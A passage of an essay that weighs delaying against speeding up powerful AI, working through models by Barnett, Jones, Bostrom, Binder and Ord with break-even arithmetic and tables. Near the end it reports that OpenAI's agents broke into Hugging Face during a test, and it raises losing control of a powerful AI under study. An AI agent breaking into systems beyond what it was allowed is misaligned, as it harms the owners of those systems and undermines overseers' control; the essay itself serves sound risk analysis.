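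This helps answer Barnett's objection that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. A commenter replied that people at the time probably couldn't have used the extra information. An eighteenth-century government that paused the steam engine for ten years would probably have learned little about climate change. AI researchers, by contrast, already have models to study and some idea of what they are looking for.

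Barnett thinks people learn about a technology mostly by using it. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because millions of people used them, which exposed problems that engineers and doctors then fixed. A pause would interrupt this process. He adds that AI models have become more reliable as companies have released them, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an act.

The incidents of July 2026, six months after he wrote, partly fit his account, since OpenAI learned from them and changed its practices. But his examples are all technologies whose failures leave enough survivors to fix them. And as a commenter called titotal pointed out, if we adapt to a technology as it spreads, adapting will be harder when it spreads very fast. Learning by use is a good argument against stopping AI altogether, but it may also be an argument for releasing it more slowly.

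Delay can also remove options. Barnett warns that a cautious society needs regulation and coercion. If stopping AI meant monitoring every large computer in the world, the people doing the monitoring might not want to give up their powers when the pause ended.

### Counting only people alive today

Someone with an existing-people view can skip the argument about the stars. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year, which is about 0.7 percent of the population of 8.2 billion. Suppose AI will either end these deaths or kill everyone. Then 60 million people die during a year's delay. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.7 percentage points, because that saves 60 million lives on average.

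Barnett's own judgments fit this rule. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by 1 point. A decade's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 7 points.

The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| AI would prevent only half of deaths | 0.4 |
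| AI would still have about a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.4 |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 0.4 |
| Years of life count instead of lives, and AI adds only 20 years to each life | 0.2 |
| AI adds 20 years to each life and also makes every year twice as good | 1.1 |
| AI would remove another 0.2% annual risk of everyone dying | 0.9 |

The fifth and sixth rows assume that people have 40 years left on average without AI. None of these changes affects the answer much, so the main disagreement is about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. In every row, someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 3 points should favour delay, and someone who thinks it would cut it by 0.1 should oppose it.

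Delaying AI can still delay cures even if medical progress is slow. Guthmann expects that new drugs would take at least seven years to win approval even if AI could design them instantly. But if cures arrive ten years after AI does, postponing AI by a year still postpones the cures by a year. The cures would be delayed less only if something else is holding them back, or if doctors can get them without general AI. Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI would be enough. He says that more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction.

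In another forum discussion, a critic objected that a society which accepted a 1 percent risk of extinction to avoid each year of delay would probably die out within a century. The arithmetic is right, since a 1 percent annual risk compounds to about 63 percent over a hundred years. But following the rule doesn't mean taking a new risk every year. If powerful AI arrives once and goes well, there may be no further risk of this kind to take.

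The person who made that reply also thought that even a view that counts only people alive today probably justified spending about ten years with AI no better than top human experts before building anything far more capable. They put only about a 7 percent chance on the world doing nearly as much to reduce the risk as this view would support. So holding this view doesn't by itself make someone an accelerationist.

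### Money or years of life?

Whether a gamble on AI is worth taking also depends on the kind of benefit it offers. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), written before his model of how much to spend on safety, Jones asks when to stop using a dangerous AI. In the paper's main example, AI makes people 10 percent richer each year but has a 1 percent annual chance of ending humanity. He says the risk figures are made up.

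A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person spends in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing it therefore costs 6 percent of a year's spending, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should start using the AI. But as they grow richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual spending.

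How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

| Annual risk | Value of an extra dollar when spending doubles | Years of AI use | Final spending, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Falls to a half | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1% | Falls to a quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 1% | Falls to an eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 2% | Any of these | 0 | The same | 0% |

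With an annual risk of 2 percent, each year of using AI costs 12 percent of spending and gains only 10 percent, so people should never start. The first and second rows are based on the same facts about AI, so even people who agree on the risk can reach very different conclusions. Jones adds that poor people have more to gain from extra money, and so more reason to gamble.

He notes a large exception if AI also lengthens lives. Its benefits are then in the same units as the danger, and additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional money does. Even people who are cautious about money can find large risks acceptable in that case. So the case for speed on behalf of existing people depends much more on curing disease and ageing than on making people richer.

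Jones's basic model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer while people wait. Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause, and later reported a coding error. In some of the corrected results, a pause is better than no pause.

### Surgery now, or a better surgeon later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) includes both longer lives and safety progress in one model. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first.

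In his simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch times 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk of dying from it can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that AI will nearly abolish ageing.

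The next version allows people to wait while AI becomes safer. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if launched today, *m*₀ the share of people who die each year without AI, and *m*₁ the share who die each year after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* is falling each year by more than

*m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Suppose the risk, *p*, starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. With Bostrom's other settings, waiting is worthwhile only while *p* falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. It falls by 2 points in the first year, so waiting is barely worthwhile, and the best delay is eight months.

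That result depends on a questionable simplification. To give people 40 years on average, the model has a fortieth of them, or 2.5 percent, die every year. The true figure is about 0.7 percent, because most people alive today are far from old age. The model therefore makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are. Using 0.73 percent in the same equation gives longer delays:

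| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | Best delay with current mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | A half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A hundredth | None | None |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 12 years |
| 20% | A half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9 years | 20 years |

The last column is somewhat too high, because more of today's population will die each year as it ages. If mortality rose by 3 percent a year, the 12 years would become about nine. That is still far longer than eight months, and long enough to justify a substantial slowdown under the same model. Where the risk is low or hardly falling, launching at once is still the best choice in both columns.

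Bostrom also considers people who care less about benefits the further off they are. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because most of those 1,400 years then count for very little.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, which Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the right approach, or the one he would endorse overall.

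### Who gets to choose the operation?

Whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, unlike a heart patient, who decides only about their own operation. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and that those who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner than those who are young and comfortable. By the break-even rule, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should wait a year only if that cuts the risk from superintelligence by about 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 percent, should wait for a cut of about 0.07 points. People also have reason to want a later launch for their children's sake and an earlier one for their parents'.

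One of Barnett's critics asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replied that he judges actions by their consequences. He isn't convinced that the difference between causing deaths and allowing them matters here, so on his view a government that delays a cure is also deciding who lives.

But someone who cares only about consequences should still worry about who makes the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If a small group controls the launch, it may choose a date that suits only its members.

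### If later generations count

Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, but a similar model can include them. Bostrom summarises one by Binder (2021), which weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while people wait. The other dangers that matter to a longtermist are those that could cause extinction, such as engineered pandemics, because ordinary deaths don't end humanity.

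Suppose AI's risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and AI would remove other dangers to humanity. If those dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay is 29 years. If their chance is 0.5 percent, the best delay is 14 years. So longtermists don't have to wait until AI is perfectly safe, and one who is very worried about pandemics might want AI almost as soon as someone who cares only about people alive today.

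In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asks more broadly whether it would be good for a burst of faster progress to put everything, from science to moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. His answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher final quality. If the end comes from something we invent, it also arrives a year sooner, so people lose a year without gaining one at the end. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song overall.

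If life is worth 1 unit a year today and 10 in the final year, advancing everything by a year gains 9 units if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. The advance is then worthwhile unless the chance of an earlier end is above 90 percent. Ord takes no position on which kind of end is likelier, and says he isn't claiming that progress is bad. He argues that we can't tell from its past benefits whether faster progress is good.

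*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, points to work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on growth and existential risk. Aschenbrenner argues that we may be in a "time of perils", when we can build terrible weapons but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could get us through it sooner. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years and each year carries a 1 percent risk of ending humanity, we have a 61 percent chance of surviving it. Halving its length raises that to 78 percent. But if the danger comes from fifty inventions, each carrying the same 1 percent risk, the chance of survival is 61 percent however quickly people make them.

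Neither Ord's argument nor Aschenbrenner's applies directly to AI. Speeding up only AI doesn't bring moral norms, laws or safety research forward by the same amount. It may leave less time to prepare, which would make the risk larger as well as sooner.

### Early delay or late delay?

A year's delay may also improve safety more at some times than at others. Bostrom divides the wait into the years before anyone can build general AI and the pause between building it and using it widely. Before it exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the system itself, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. He expects safety research to then progress very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that as the easier problems run out.

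On these assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best pause after building general AI is often months or a few years. In some scenarios it is even worth reaching general AI sooner, so that people can make this rapid progress without waiting too long overall.

His model also includes safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. An AI with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five on average, and passes three in a row about half the time. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still help, because developers can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

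The strategy works only if developers can study a powerful AI without losing control of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that the period set aside for safety research could be dangerous. If so, the case is stronger for doing more of that research on weaker systems and taking longer to reach the strongest ones.

Bostrom's plan also depends on someone being able to pause. A company three months ahead of its rivals can't pause for a year without losing its lead, unless the others pause too. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the world may become more dangerous during it, for instance if AI has already made biological weapons easier to build. Someone who accepts his plan therefore has little reason to slow AI today, but good reason to work now on the tests and agreements that a later pause would need.
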